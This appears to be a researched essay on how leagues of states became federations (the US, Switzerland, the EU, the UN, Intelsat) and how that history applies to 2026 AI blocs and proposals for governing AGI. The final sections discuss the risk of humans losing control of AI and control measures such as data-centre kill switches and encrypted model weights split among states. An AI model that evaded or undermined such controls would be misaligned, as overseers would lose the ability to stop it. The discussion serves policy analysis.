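Glencross thinks Spinelli exaggerated how much the American founding settled. In 1798 Kentucky and Virginia claimed that states need not obey federal laws they thought unconstitutional, and in 1832 South Carolina tried to block a federal tariff on the same grounds. The Supreme Court could not settle who had the last word. The Americans had taken eight years to change their form of government, and it took more than seventy more, and the Civil War, to settle that question and establish that the change was permanent.

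### Switzerland's league within a league

The Swiss Federal Treaty of 1815 joined 22 cantons in a confederation. Each canton had one vote in a common assembly, the Diet, and sent troops to a common army. The treaty had no procedure for amendment. Liberals drafted a stronger constitution in 1832, but the plan collapsed the next year when voters in Lucerne, the intended capital, rejected it.

The argument about central power then merged with a religious one. In 1844 Lucerne's conservative government invited the Jesuits to teach there, and armed volunteers from liberal cantons twice tried to overthrow it. In December 1845 Lucerne and six other Catholic cantons formed a defensive alliance, which its opponents called the Sonderbund, or separate league. The seven had good reason to be afraid, but to the other cantons their alliance looked like the start of a secession. Austria and France, which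 did not want a strong liberal state on their borders, sympathized with the alliance.

The treaty of 1815 banned alliances between cantons that harmed the rest. An election in St Gallen in 1847 gave the liberals their twelfth canton and with it a majority in the Diet, which ordered the Sonderbund to dissolve. When it refused, the majority went to war that November. The fighting lasted less than four weeks and killed about a hundred people. The majority's general, Guillaume-Henri Dufour, told his soldiers to protect civilians and the wounded, which made it easier for the two sides to live together afterwards.

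A Swiss committee began to write a federal constitution in February 1848. Revolutions broke out in Paris that month and in Vienna and Berlin in March, so the neighbouring monarchies were too busy to interfere. Six and a half cantons voted against the constitution (some cantons count as halves). In September the Diet declared it in force for every canton, without the unanimous consent that many conservatives thought the old treaty required.

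The defeated cantons received favorable terms. Small cantons had as many seats as large ones in the new parliament's second chamber, and cantons kept control of schools and churches. The federal government took over customs duties and then abolished hundreds of internal tolls. Later amendments needed only a majority of voters and a majority of cantons.

Spillover does not explain this transition well, because businesses had wanted a common market for years but the cantons' tolls survived until a political union removed them. The Swiss case also shows how a partial union can form inside a larger one when members no longer trust the common institutions to protect them. The majority defeated the Sonderbund quickly because it had far more soldiers and no foreign army intervened. A league with two evenly matched factions could have had a much longer war and ended without a federation.

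### Europe since 1951

The European Coal and Steel Community covered only two industries but had unusually strong powers. The six countries that later founded the European Economic Community signed its treaty in April 1951. Its independent High Authority could give binding orders to coal and steel companies and fine them. It could also charge them a levy on their output, so it did not have to ask governments for money. The treaty had a term of fifty years. Jean Monnet, the French official who devised the plan and led the High Authority, hoped the Community would be the first step towards a European federation.

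The same six governments soon tried to pool their armies. They signed a treaty for a European Defence Community in May 1952, while the Korean War made a Soviet attack in Europe seem possible. Spinelli persuaded Italy's leaders that a common army needed an elected government to control it, and an assembly drafted a constitution for a political community. But Stalin died in March 1953 and the fighting in Korea stopped that July. In August 1954 the French parliament voted 319 to 264 to put the defence treaty aside, which also ended the plan for a political community. The Western allies brought West Germany into NATO instead.

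France's vote fits Parent's view that states unite only when weaker arrangements will not protect them, because NATO was already protecting the six. The vote also split the federalists, some of whom accepted the step-by-step route through a common market in 1956, while Spinelli's followers rejected it.

The biggest legal change came from judges. Van Gend en Loos, a Dutch transport company, complained that the Netherlands had raised a duty on a chemical from West Germany, although the Treaty of Rome banned such increases. In 1963 the Community's Court of Justice ruled that the company could rely on the treaty directly in a Dutch court. The next year, in a case that began when an Italian, Flaminio Costa, refused to pay a small electricity bill, the court ruled that Community law overrides national law, including laws that a parliament passes later.

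The treaty stated neither rule plainly, and three of the six governments had argued against the company in the first case. But national courts could ask the Court of Justice what Community law meant and then apply the answer themselves, so a government that disobeyed would often be defying its own judges. This gave the Community much of what Hamilton wanted, law that reached individuals, without any federal police. The arrangement depended on national judges, who were slow to cooperate. France's highest administrative court did not fully accept the rule until 1989, and Germany's constitutional court still reserves the right to reject it in extreme cases.

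While the Court's power was growing, the governments took back some of their own. In 1965 the Commission proposed giving the Community its own revenue from customs duties and farm levies, and its parliament more say. Majority voting on many subjects was also due to begin in January 1966. De Gaulle withdrew France's representatives for seven months. The crisis ended with the Luxembourg Compromise, in which France maintained that when a country's very important interests were at stake, talks must continue until everyone agreed. The other five disagreed and the treaty did not change, but for almost twenty years governments rarely outvoted each other.

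Haas had been right about much of the economy. The customs union was complete in July 1968, eighteen months early. But no political community had formed by the end of 1969, and in the mid-1970s Haas called his own theory "obsolete". Niemann and Schmitter think critics have made too much of the failed forecast, because neofunctionalists had stopped predicting a fixed end point by the early 1960s. Without that prediction, the theory is more cautious but also much harder to disprove.

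Integration sped up again in the 1980s. Spinelli, by then a member of the European Parliament, founded a group of federalists there in 1980 and led the drafting of a new treaty. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Federalism in the EP* (2024) traces the group's influence. The Parliament approved the draft treaty in February 1984 by 237 votes to 31. Under its version of the American nine-state rule, once a majority of countries with two-thirds of the Community's population had ratified, their governments could decide when the treaty would take effect and how to deal with the countries that had not ratified.

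National governments did not adopt the draft, but in 1986 they signed the Single European Act, which allowed majority votes on most laws needed for a single market by the end of 1992. Large companies and the Commission had campaigned for that market, as Haas would have expected. Governments could also see that a single veto might block any of the roughly 300 laws it needed. Spinelli's draft made the smaller reform look moderate. His approach and Monnet's seem to have worked better together than either did alone.

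Treaties in 1992, 1997, 2001 and 2007 extended majority voting further. Each needed every member's consent, and voters in Denmark and Ireland at first rejected some of them, then accepted them in second votes. In 2002–03 a convention modelled partly on the one in Philadelphia wrote a European constitution, but the constitution still needed ratification by every member, so it failed when French and Dutch voters rejected it in 2005. Governments put most of its contents into the 2007 Treaty of Lisbon.

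When Britain blocked a change to the EU treaties in 2011, 25 of the 27 members wrote a separate treaty on budget discipline. It took effect after twelve of the seventeen countries using the euro ratified it. So Europeans have used the American device too, though only for a limited subject and outside the main treaties.

In 2026 the EU still needs unanimity on taxes, most foreign and defence policy, new members and treaty change. Leaders can move some subjects to majority voting without a new treaty, but they must agree to do so unanimously, and any national parliament can block the move. Governments have also found ways around a veto. In December 2025 they used an emergency clause to vote by qualified majority to keep Russian state assets frozen indefinitely. Previously, every member had to agree to renew the freeze every six months.

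After 75 years, the EU has integrated furthest in law, but McNamara and Kelemen (2021), in *State-building and the European Union*, find that it remains weak in money, administration and force. They argue that rulers centralised power most completely when both markets and military danger pushed them to, and that in Europe the pressure came mainly from markets. This evidence supports Haas's view of markets and Spinelli's view of nearly everything else.

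### The review that never came, and one that did

When the UN was founded in 1945, many small countries disliked the veto, and the great powers offered them the prospect of a later review of the Charter. Under Article 109, two-thirds of the General Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council can call a review conference, and no country can veto the call. If nobody had called one within ten years, the question would go on the Assembly's agenda automatically.

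In 1955 the UN General Assembly decided to hold a conference to review the Charter "at an appropriate time" and set up a committee to choose the date. The committee kept postponing the choice and stopped reporting in 1967, and the UN has never held the conference. Cold War hostility made it unattractive, but the rule for amending the Charter was a deeper obstacle. Any change needs ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Countries that wanted to abolish the veto could therefore call a conference, but any permanent member could block the change. They did succeed on a smaller matter in the 1960s, when amendments enlarged the Security Council from eleven members to fifteen but left the veto untouched.

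Intelsat, an international organisation that owned and ran communications satellites, held its scheduled renegotiation. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States, Western European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in August 1964. The Americans had the technology and wanted a quick success in the space race. They got most of the votes and the right to have an American company, COMSAT, run the system. In return, they promised to negotiate permanent rules later.

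Votes depended on expected use. Forethought puts the first American share at 60.1%, but the annex to the agreement gives 61%, with 30.5% for the Europeans and 8.5% for Canada, Japan and Australia together. Newcomers could have at most 17% in total, taken from all the founders in proportion, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6% (83% of 61%). But the most important decisions also needed 12.5% from other members, which required at least one European vote because the three non-European allies had only 8.5%. On some matters, including budgets and contracts, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after sixty days, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently.

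Talks on permanent rules for Intelsat began in February 1969, and the new agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system, moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979, and gave every member country one vote in a new assembly.

The interim agreements had no expiry date, so the United States could have stalled and kept its majority. It had reasons not to. It had already made the early decisions it cared about most, including the type of satellite. Other countries were developing their own technology and were increasingly able to threaten to build separate systems. The final conference could settle disputed passages by a two-thirds vote. The promise to renegotiate was useful mainly because American bargaining power was falling. A leader whose advantage was growing might have signed the same promise in 1964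 and ignored it in 1969.

The Soviet Union and eight partners, including Poland, Cuba and Mongolia, set up Intersputnik in November 1971. Each member had one vote, which sounded fairer than Intelsat's voting system, but the organisation stayed small. The two systems did not cut their members off from each other. In September 1971 Washington and Moscow agreed to run their emergency hotline through satellites, with one circuit on Intelsat and one on a Soviet system. Moscow joined Intelsat in the early 1990s and stayed in Intersputnik.

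Intelsat developed much as Mitrany would have predicted. It did its job, admitted more countries and changed its rules as the technology spread, but it never acquired powers over anything except satellites. Its members privatised it in 2001 under pressure from cables and competing satellites.

### Which devices helped?

The amendment rule mattered most in these cases. If each of six members independently has a 90% chance of accepting a proposed change, the chance that all accept is 0.9⁶, or 53%.

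| Members | Chance that all accept | Chance that three-quarters accept |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 53% | 89% |
| 13 | 25% | 97% |
| 27 | 6% | 99% |

Each new member makes reform less likely under unanimity, while under the three-quarters rule reform becomes more likely in this example as membership grows. Under the UN's rule, the chance is about 59%, almost entirely because all five permanent members must ratify. Real governments negotiate until a text suits them, so European treaties have passed more often than the table would predict. But a government that knows its vote is essential can hold out for a concession, which the calculation leaves out. Founders who want growth should therefore agree on majority amendment while the union is small, although that is when governments know least about what a majority might later do to them.

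States that want a union can get around a veto by starting without the states that refuse, as the nine-state rule allowed, if the union can manage without them. The Americans managed without Rhode Island for a year.

The effect of a scheduled renegotiation depends on what happens if the talks fail. Suppose the leading state gets 6 units a year under the founding rules and the other members together get 4, and new rules would reverse this. If the old rules continue until everyone agrees, the leader gains 2 a year by stalling. If they expire and leave each side with 2, the leader does better by accepting the new rules, which give it 4. But the others also lose if the talks fail. If the chance of failure is q, they can expect 6(1 − q) + 2q, which is more than their present 4 only if q is below one half. If a lapse would instead cause a disaster worth −20 to them, q must be below 1/13, or about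 8%. Expiry dates therefore suit commercial bodies such as Intelsat better than agreements that prevent a catastrophe. In those agreements, it would be safer for only the leader's special privileges to expire while the basic controls continue.

An expiry date can also reassure governments that a commitment is not permanent, but it was not enough to get the American import duty proposed in 1783 adopted. The coal and steel treaty expired in July 2002, which drew little attention because the EU had already taken over its work.

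The American and Swiss federations took control of customs duties at the start. The European Community got its own revenue in 1970, after de Gaulle left office, but the EU's budget is still only about 1% of its members' combined income, and most of it comes from national contributions. Courts were able to add more power, with less open resistance, because the treaties already contained detailed rules and national judges were independent. A similar court would achieve much less among governments that control their judges. Niemann and Schmitter accept that neofunctionalism itself assumes democratic members with developed economies.

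### Did any league become a federation without a war?

| Union | From league to federation | Time | War or threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1781–1789 | 8 years | A recent war, British troops still in frontier forts and a farmers' revolt |
| Switzerland | 1815–1848 | 33 years | A civil war and the risk of foreign intervention |
| Australia | 1886–1901 | 15 years | No war at home; some fear of rival empires |
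| European Union | Not yet a federation | 75 years so far | The Soviet threat until 1991, and Russia since |
| United Nations | Still a league | 81 years so far | The danger of nuclear war |

Australia is the best example of a peaceful transition. From 1886 several colonies sent members to a Federal Council, which could pass laws on a few subjects but had no revenue or executive. New South Wales, one of the two largest colonies, never joined. Elected delegates wrote a federal constitution in 1897–98, voters approved it, and the federation began in 1901. The colonists worried about Germany and France in the Pacific and wanted to keep out Asian immigrants, but nobody was about to attack them. They also shared a language and a monarch, and the British navy defended them all. None of the colonies had been a sovereign state, so their success is weak evidence about whether rival powers could do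 the same.

Economic ties alone have rarely led states to federate. Most German states belonged to a customs union under Prussian leadership from 1834. In 1866 its other large members, including Bavaria, Saxony and Hanover, fought beside Austria against Prussia, while officials went on collecting the common duties. Prussian military victories, rather than spillover from the customs union, made Germany a federation in 1871.

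A threat does not always lead to union, either. The Soviet threat helped produce the European defence treaty, but most of Western Europe preferred American protection to a federation of its own. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Börzel (2023), in *European Integration and the War in Ukraine*, considered whether military danger might push members to give the EU money and force. An early assessment, *Bellicist integration?* (2022), had found that the invasion mostly strengthened national governments, with the EU's help. That pattern continued in 2025, when the EU agreed to borrow up to €150 billion for defence but to lend the money to member states, which buy the weapons and command the troops.

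Freudlsperger and Schimmelfennig (2022), in *Transboundary crises and political development*, argue that war is unnecessary because other cross-border crises can now have the same effect. The best evidence for this is the pandemic. In July 2020, within months of its start, governments that had long refused large joint borrowing agreed to it for a €750 billion recovery fund. But the fund was temporary, and creating it required a unanimous vote.

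## Is AI already dividing states into rival blocs?

Within the past year, AI has led the United States and China to gather two separate groups of states, whereas the pandemic led Europe's governments to borrow together inside a union they already had. The American group, Pax Silica, deals with the minerals, chips and energy that AI needs. The Chinese group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), offers training and a say in technical standards, mainly to developing countries. In August 2026, American officials drafted a letter telling other governments that they could not belong to both.

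### A declaration and a treaty

The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the Pax Silica Declaration in December 2025. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF. The signatories cooperate on critical minerals, energy, semiconductors, manufacturing and AI infrastructure, and want to rely less on vulnerable supply chains. Their main worry is dependence on China, according to Jewish Insider's report on the group's June summit, *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). In June, 35 countries, some of them outside Pax Silica, signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies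 over strict regulation.

The declaration is not binding, so Pax Silica is looser than a league and more like an alliance without the promise of defence. Its strength comes from American export law, under which the US government can forbid a company to sell a chip abroad and prosecute anyone who does. Hamilton wanted a union to have that kind of power over individuals, but in Pax Silica only the United States has it, and the other members have no vote on its use.

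WAICO has a more formal structure. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation. A Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. The Council can admit observers and set up working groups, and any state may join the organisation. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software among WAICO's main functions.

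WAICO has a treaty and permanent organs, so it is a confederation in form. But it has no court, and its work consists of training, matching suppliers with buyers, and standards that governments would apply themselves. The Council's voting rule will matter much more if the Council ever has something to enforce. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments, the researcher Veronika Blablová writes that little is known about the organisation's funding or how it will work. She thinks it mostly groups together projects that China was already running with individual countries.

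| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Leading state | United States | China |
| Founded | December 2025 | July 2026, after a Chinese proposal in July 2025 |
| Legal form | Non-binding declaration | Treaty |
| Members | 25 in August 2026 | 38 in August 2026 |
| Who may join | Countries that Washington regards as trusted partners | Any state |
| What members hope for | Investment, technology and a place in AI supply chains | Training, cheap models and a voice on standards |

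Neither group is a union of democracies. Pax Silica includes Kazakhstan, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, none of which has competitive national elections. WAICO includes China, Russia, Iran and Belarus, but also three democracies: Brazil, South Africa and Senegal. Mahbubani predicted that democracies outside the West would put their interests ahead of shared values. Several did so by joining WAICO, although India, his main example, joined Pax Silica.

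WAICO grew quickly at first. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia, signed at the end of July, and it had 38 members by mid-August. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the first 37 members have nearly half the world's population and territory. Their actual share of the population is about 40%, including 17 percentage points from China alone. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Three days later, while the organisation was still being set up, the Chinese foreign ministry said that China was the first country to ratify and still counted 38 founding members (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, Xinhua, 2026).

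### "You can't have it both ways"

In August, Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) made public the State Department's draft letter to the 35 signatories of the June statement. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), an article in a Chinese state-run newspaper, reproduces several of the passages Reuters quoted. The letter tells governments that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and that Pax Silica is a commitment incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It does not mention China or WAICO, but an American official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways".

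The draft had no date, and Washington had not sent it by the middle of August, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). It may never have gone out in that form. But by October the State Department was taking the same position in public. It said that countries could not be trusted partners in Pax Silica "while substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision, according to the Associated Press' *As the US and China divide the world into AI blocs* (2026). The word "substantively" might allow a country to keep a seat in Shanghai if it did little with it.

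China's official position is that no country should have to choose. Its embassy in Washington said the two countries should use their respective strengths "rather than guarding against each other", and the foreign ministry says it welcomes more members. In a position paper that July, China also argued that each country has the right to choose its own path in digital technology. This appeals to governments that dislike American conditions, but Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19, another of the CEIAS contributors, argues that in practice this kind of sovereignty means deferring to state control of information. China also has little reason to object to double membership, because it is trying to attract America's partners. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that Beijing has to court other countries while Washington already has a network of allies.

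Suppose the United States made countries choose between Pax Silica and WAICO. A country that values Pax Silica at 5 units and WAICO at 2 would leave WAICO and lose 2 units. A country that values Pax Silica at 3 and WAICO at 4 would leave Pax Silica and take its minerals and data centres with it. The United States would have a more loyal but smaller group, and it would have pushed the second country towards China. In the earlier ten-state model, outsiders were also more willing to join a union when they could keep their old partners.

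Countries may lose very little by leaving WAICO, because non-members can also download the main Chinese models. An ultimatum could therefore lead members to leave without changing which software people use. China could give members more to lose by tying loans or investment to membership, but that would undermine its claim that it does not make countries choose sides.

### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica. Three weeks later he signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. Kazakhstan's critical minerals and cheap electricity make it attractive to both sides. According to the Associated Press, its government has signed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion, involving the American chipmaker Nvidia, to build a "data center valley". Chinese direct investment there reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. Xinhua's *Mankind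 creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev praised China's leadership at the Shanghai conference and said WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI.

Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told the Associated Press, "We don't want this binary choice," but she thought Kazakhstan was in a "very precarious spot". It has long borders with both China and Russia, so it can hardly give up its ties with either. But only American companies can supply the best chips for its data centres.

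Ukraine faced a harder choice in 2013, because Russia's customs union and the EU agreement had incompatible tariff rules. A non-binding declaration on supply chains and a body that trains officials do not conflict in this way, so Kazakhstan has to choose only if one of the two powers insists. That could change if WAICO adopted technical standards that American equipment did not meet, or if the United States sold chips only to data centres without Chinese equipment.

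For now, Kazakhstan's position gives it bargaining power. Chan calls such countries "swing countries", and each side has a reason to offer them more while they remain undecided. But the Associated Press describes Kazakhstan as a rare case. Most countries that have joined one group have not joined the other. They may be wary of Washington's reaction, or they may simply have had more to gain from one side.

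### Chips can be stopped, models are harder

The economist García-Herrero (2026), in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI*, argues that chips and AI models will divide differently. Governments can count chips and stop them at a border, but a company cannot recall an open-weight model after publishing its trained parameters for anyone to download and run.

The latest US chip rule restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced AI chips even outside China. Chinese AI companies had got around earlier export controls by renting computing power from data centres abroad, so that the chips never entered China. Since 19 November 2026, advanced AI chips have needed a US licence if they are in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). The Chinese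 company Moonshot would expect the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all foreign computing power, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026).

The rule probably puts more pressure on undecided countries than the letter did. In Malaysia, which is a member of WAICO, the owner of a data centre with American chips now needs the US government's permission to keep serving Chinese customers on a large scale, whatever agreements Malaysia has signed.

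The split is incomplete even in hardware. In December 2025, the month it launched Pax Silica, the United States announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Trade also flows from China, which refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, which chipmakers and many other manufacturers need. Qi and Yin cite a Wall Street Journal report that Apple has been testing memory chips from two Chinese companies because data centres have caused a shortage, although the Trump administration does not want it to buy them. Pax Silica is meant to reduce dependence on China, but new mines and refineries take years to build.

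Software moves between the blocs much more easily. Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, just before the Shanghai conference. By August it ranked in the top three on one index of model performance, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), and it was much cheaper to run than the leading American models. ChinaTechNews reports that users downloaded the Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, three billion times in six months, compared with 418 million downloads of Google's Gemma in 2026. Chatham House gives a much lower total for Qwen, nearly one billion since the models first came out. Download counts are a rough measure, since one company's automated systems can fetch the same model thousands of times. Both Qwen figures still suggest that developers worldwide, including in Pax Silica countries, use Chinese models.

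García-Herrero is right that nobody can withdraw a published model, but each new model requires a separate decision to publish. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download their models. If China stopped publishing them, the old models would stay in use but fall behind within months. Software could then divide almost as sharply as hardware, though later. The United States has already tried something similar. Blablová notes that it briefly required export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models, and she thinks such sudden changes could make China look like the more predictable partner.

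### Where the two sides still meet

The United Nations has the widest membership of any forum on AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and an annual dialogue among governments. It approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The dialogue first met in Geneva that July. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) limits both the panel and the dialogue to civilian uses of AI, so neither covers the weapons that each side fears most.

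WAICO is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), although its agreement promises to support the UN's work. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and told the conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". His presence helps China present its organisation as an addition to the UN.

The two governments have also dealt with each other directly. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is only a few words long and has no means of verification, but it covers the most dangerous military use, which the UN process leaves out. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, two months before WAICO's founding.

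Britain will hold the 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of major economies, and wants to use the forum to reach a broader agreement on AI. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, November 2026).

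The G20 suits the purpose because its membership spans both groups. China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa belong to both the G20 and WAICO, and five of Pax Silica's seven founders are G20 members. But the G20 works by consensus and cannot bind its members, so it is weaker than most leagues. The United States also boycotted its 2025 summit in Johannesburg, and China may doubt Britain's neutrality as host because Britain is a founder of Pax Silica. The Compact has a reasonable chance of producing shared language on human control, which Xi also says he wants, although Chatham House points out that in China this effectively means control by Communist Party bodies. Independent checks on laboratories would be much harder to agree on.

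### Which came first, the rivalry or the groups?

According to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026), China proposed WAICO, a world AI organisation, on 26 July 2025. Pax Silica began almost five months later, so it cannot have provoked the proposal. WAICO is also unlikely to have caused Pax Silica, which responds to a different problem, dependence on Chinese minerals and on a few chip factories in East Asia. China had shown how serious the dependence on its minerals was by restricting exports of rare earths in 2025.

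The rivalry is older than both groups. The United States broadly restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and a year later China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative, which SESEC treats as the groundwork for WAICO. Similarly, Europe had largely divided in the 1940s before NATO gave one side a treaty. But the groups have begun to affect the rivalry. American officials were drafting their letter within a month of the signing in Shanghai, and Chinese commentators then cited the draft as proof that Washington wanted to draw a "digital curtain" across the world.

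The steps from exclusion to hostile camps have gone further in some respects than in others.

| Step | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Exclusion from something valuable | Under way for advanced chips, much less so for models |
| Fear of the other side | Strong between the two governments, with little sign of it among most of their partners |
| Arming | Both governments are developing military AI, but neither group has a military role |
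| A counter-alliance | WAICO's members have not promised to defend each other or to restrict trade with anyone |
| Pressure on undecided states | Begun, mainly by the United States |
| Leaders who gain from the conflict | Some signs, such as President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" |

Rival blocs are groups of states that treat each other's strength as a threat and organise against it. The American and Chinese governments come close to doing this, but most of their partners do not. Brazil and Kenya were not opposing the United States when they joined an organisation that offers training, and Pax Silica's members still trade heavily with China.

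In 1947 Stalin kept Poland and Czechoslovakia out of the Marshall Plan. Today the leader of Pax Silica objects to double membership, while China has not forbidden WAICO's members to join Pax Silica. If China made similar demands, or stopped releasing its best models outside its own group, countries like Kazakhstan would find it much harder to stay in both.

AI could be dangerous even without a clean split, however. Nearly all the most capable models come from companies in the United States and China. The two governments could cause a serious accident by racing each other, even if every other country belonged to both Pax Silica and WAICO. Neither group has any power to slow that race.

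## What international arrangements have been proposed for advanced AI?

Pax Silica and WAICO have no authority over how the leading companies build more powerful AI, or over who would control it. Since 2024, researchers and one company leader have proposed arrangements that would govern both. Most of these concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which broadly means AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, and superintelligence, which would be far more capable than any person. Some would have a group of democracies build AGI first, while others would have the United States and China slow or stop development together. The table outlines five of these proposals.

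| Proposal | Founders | What they would do together | Enforcement | Outsiders | Plan for change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entente (2024) | Democracies | Keep a lead in AI | Chip controls and military superiority | Share the benefits if they support the coalition | Grow until rivals accept its terms |
| Intelsat for AGI (2026) | Nine democracies | Build AGI and license other large projects | Exclusion from AI trade; kill switches | Share the benefits if they stay out of the race | New rules within five years of AGI, or by 2045 |
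| Open Global Investment (2025) | Companies and their shareholders | Own the companies that build AGI | Company law and the host government | May buy shares | Governments add agreements as they can |
| Plan A (2026) | The United States and China | Slow down and publish research | Each can destroy the other's data centres | Join as observers with little or no vote | Pause in the mid-2030s; superintelligence around 2040 |
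| Draft treaty to halt superintelligence (2025) | A coalition led by the United States and China | Limit training and ban dangerous research | Chip tracking and inspection; force as a last resort | Face pressure not to build it | Continue until development is safe |

### Amodei's entente and Tegmark's reply

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente" of democracies in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". The coalition would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its strategy. Amodei hoped that as more countries supported it, the remaining adversaries would see they were better off accepting the same terms. The result might be an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept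 the position they held when the Cold War ended.

Streit had made a similar case in 1939 for a union so strong and so open to new members that nobody would gain by opposing it. Under either plan, a ruler who would lose power by accepting the terms has no reason to accept them. Amodei's entente is also looser than Streit's union, because he described no court, vote or other means for the allies to restrain the United States.

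Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, replied within days in "The Hopium Wars". He called the competition a "suicide race" because companies were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, and everyone would lose if nobody could control it, whichever country built it first. Tegmark wanted the United States and China each to impose safety standards on its own companies. He thought both would do so out of self-interest, and could then press other countries to follow.

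The disagreement depends on how much racing adds to the risk of losing control of AI, and on how bad it would be for an autocracy to lead. Suppose a future led by democracies is worth 100, one led by an autocracy 40, and one in which people lose control 0. Suppose also that, if people keep control, democracies have a 90% chance of leading if they race and a 60% chance under a joint slowdown. A slowdown with a 5% risk of losing control is then worth about 72, and racing is worth more only if its risk of losing control is below about 23%. For someone who thinks an autocratic lead would be as bad as losing control, that threshold rises to about 37%.

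Both men have since developed their positions. In "The Adolescence of Technology", a January 2026 essay, Amodei still wanted to deny chips to autocracies, but partly so that democracies could use some of their lead to build AI more carefully. He also warned that democratic governments might turn AI against their own citizens. Tegmark's institute published a statement in October 2025 that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Both therefore want more time, but Tegmark would hold back everyone rather than only rivals.

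### An Intelsat for AGI

An entente needs rules if its members are to have any influence over its leader. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested that the United States and its allies train the most advanced models together, in partnership with companies. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes such a project in detail and includes a draft treaty. The plan is called "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite organisation that began under temporary rules favourable to the Americans. It defines AGI strictly, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

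The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of chips. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later. China, Taiwan, other economies and very large companies could buy shares as non-founding members.

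The project would hire one or more existing AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations without the project's approval. Approved developers would also have to show that their models could not do much AI research. The project would aim for a temporary monopoly because, without a close rival, it could stop for a few months at a dangerous point, or develop helpful uses of AI before military ones. The extra money would probably bring AGI sooner, which Forethought accepts in exchange for more control over what happens next.

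Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they did not attack members, for example by hacking, or train models above the limit without permission. They would receive a share of the profits, access to some of the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would exclude all other countries from AI-related trade. These benefits would mainly reward outsiders for not competing, whereas the founders in the earlier ten-state model paid outsiders to join.

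Trade sanctions would not restrain the United States, which would lead the project and host half of its data centres. Forethought therefore proposes that the leaders of all nine founding states have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the finished model and divide it among the founding states, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock it.

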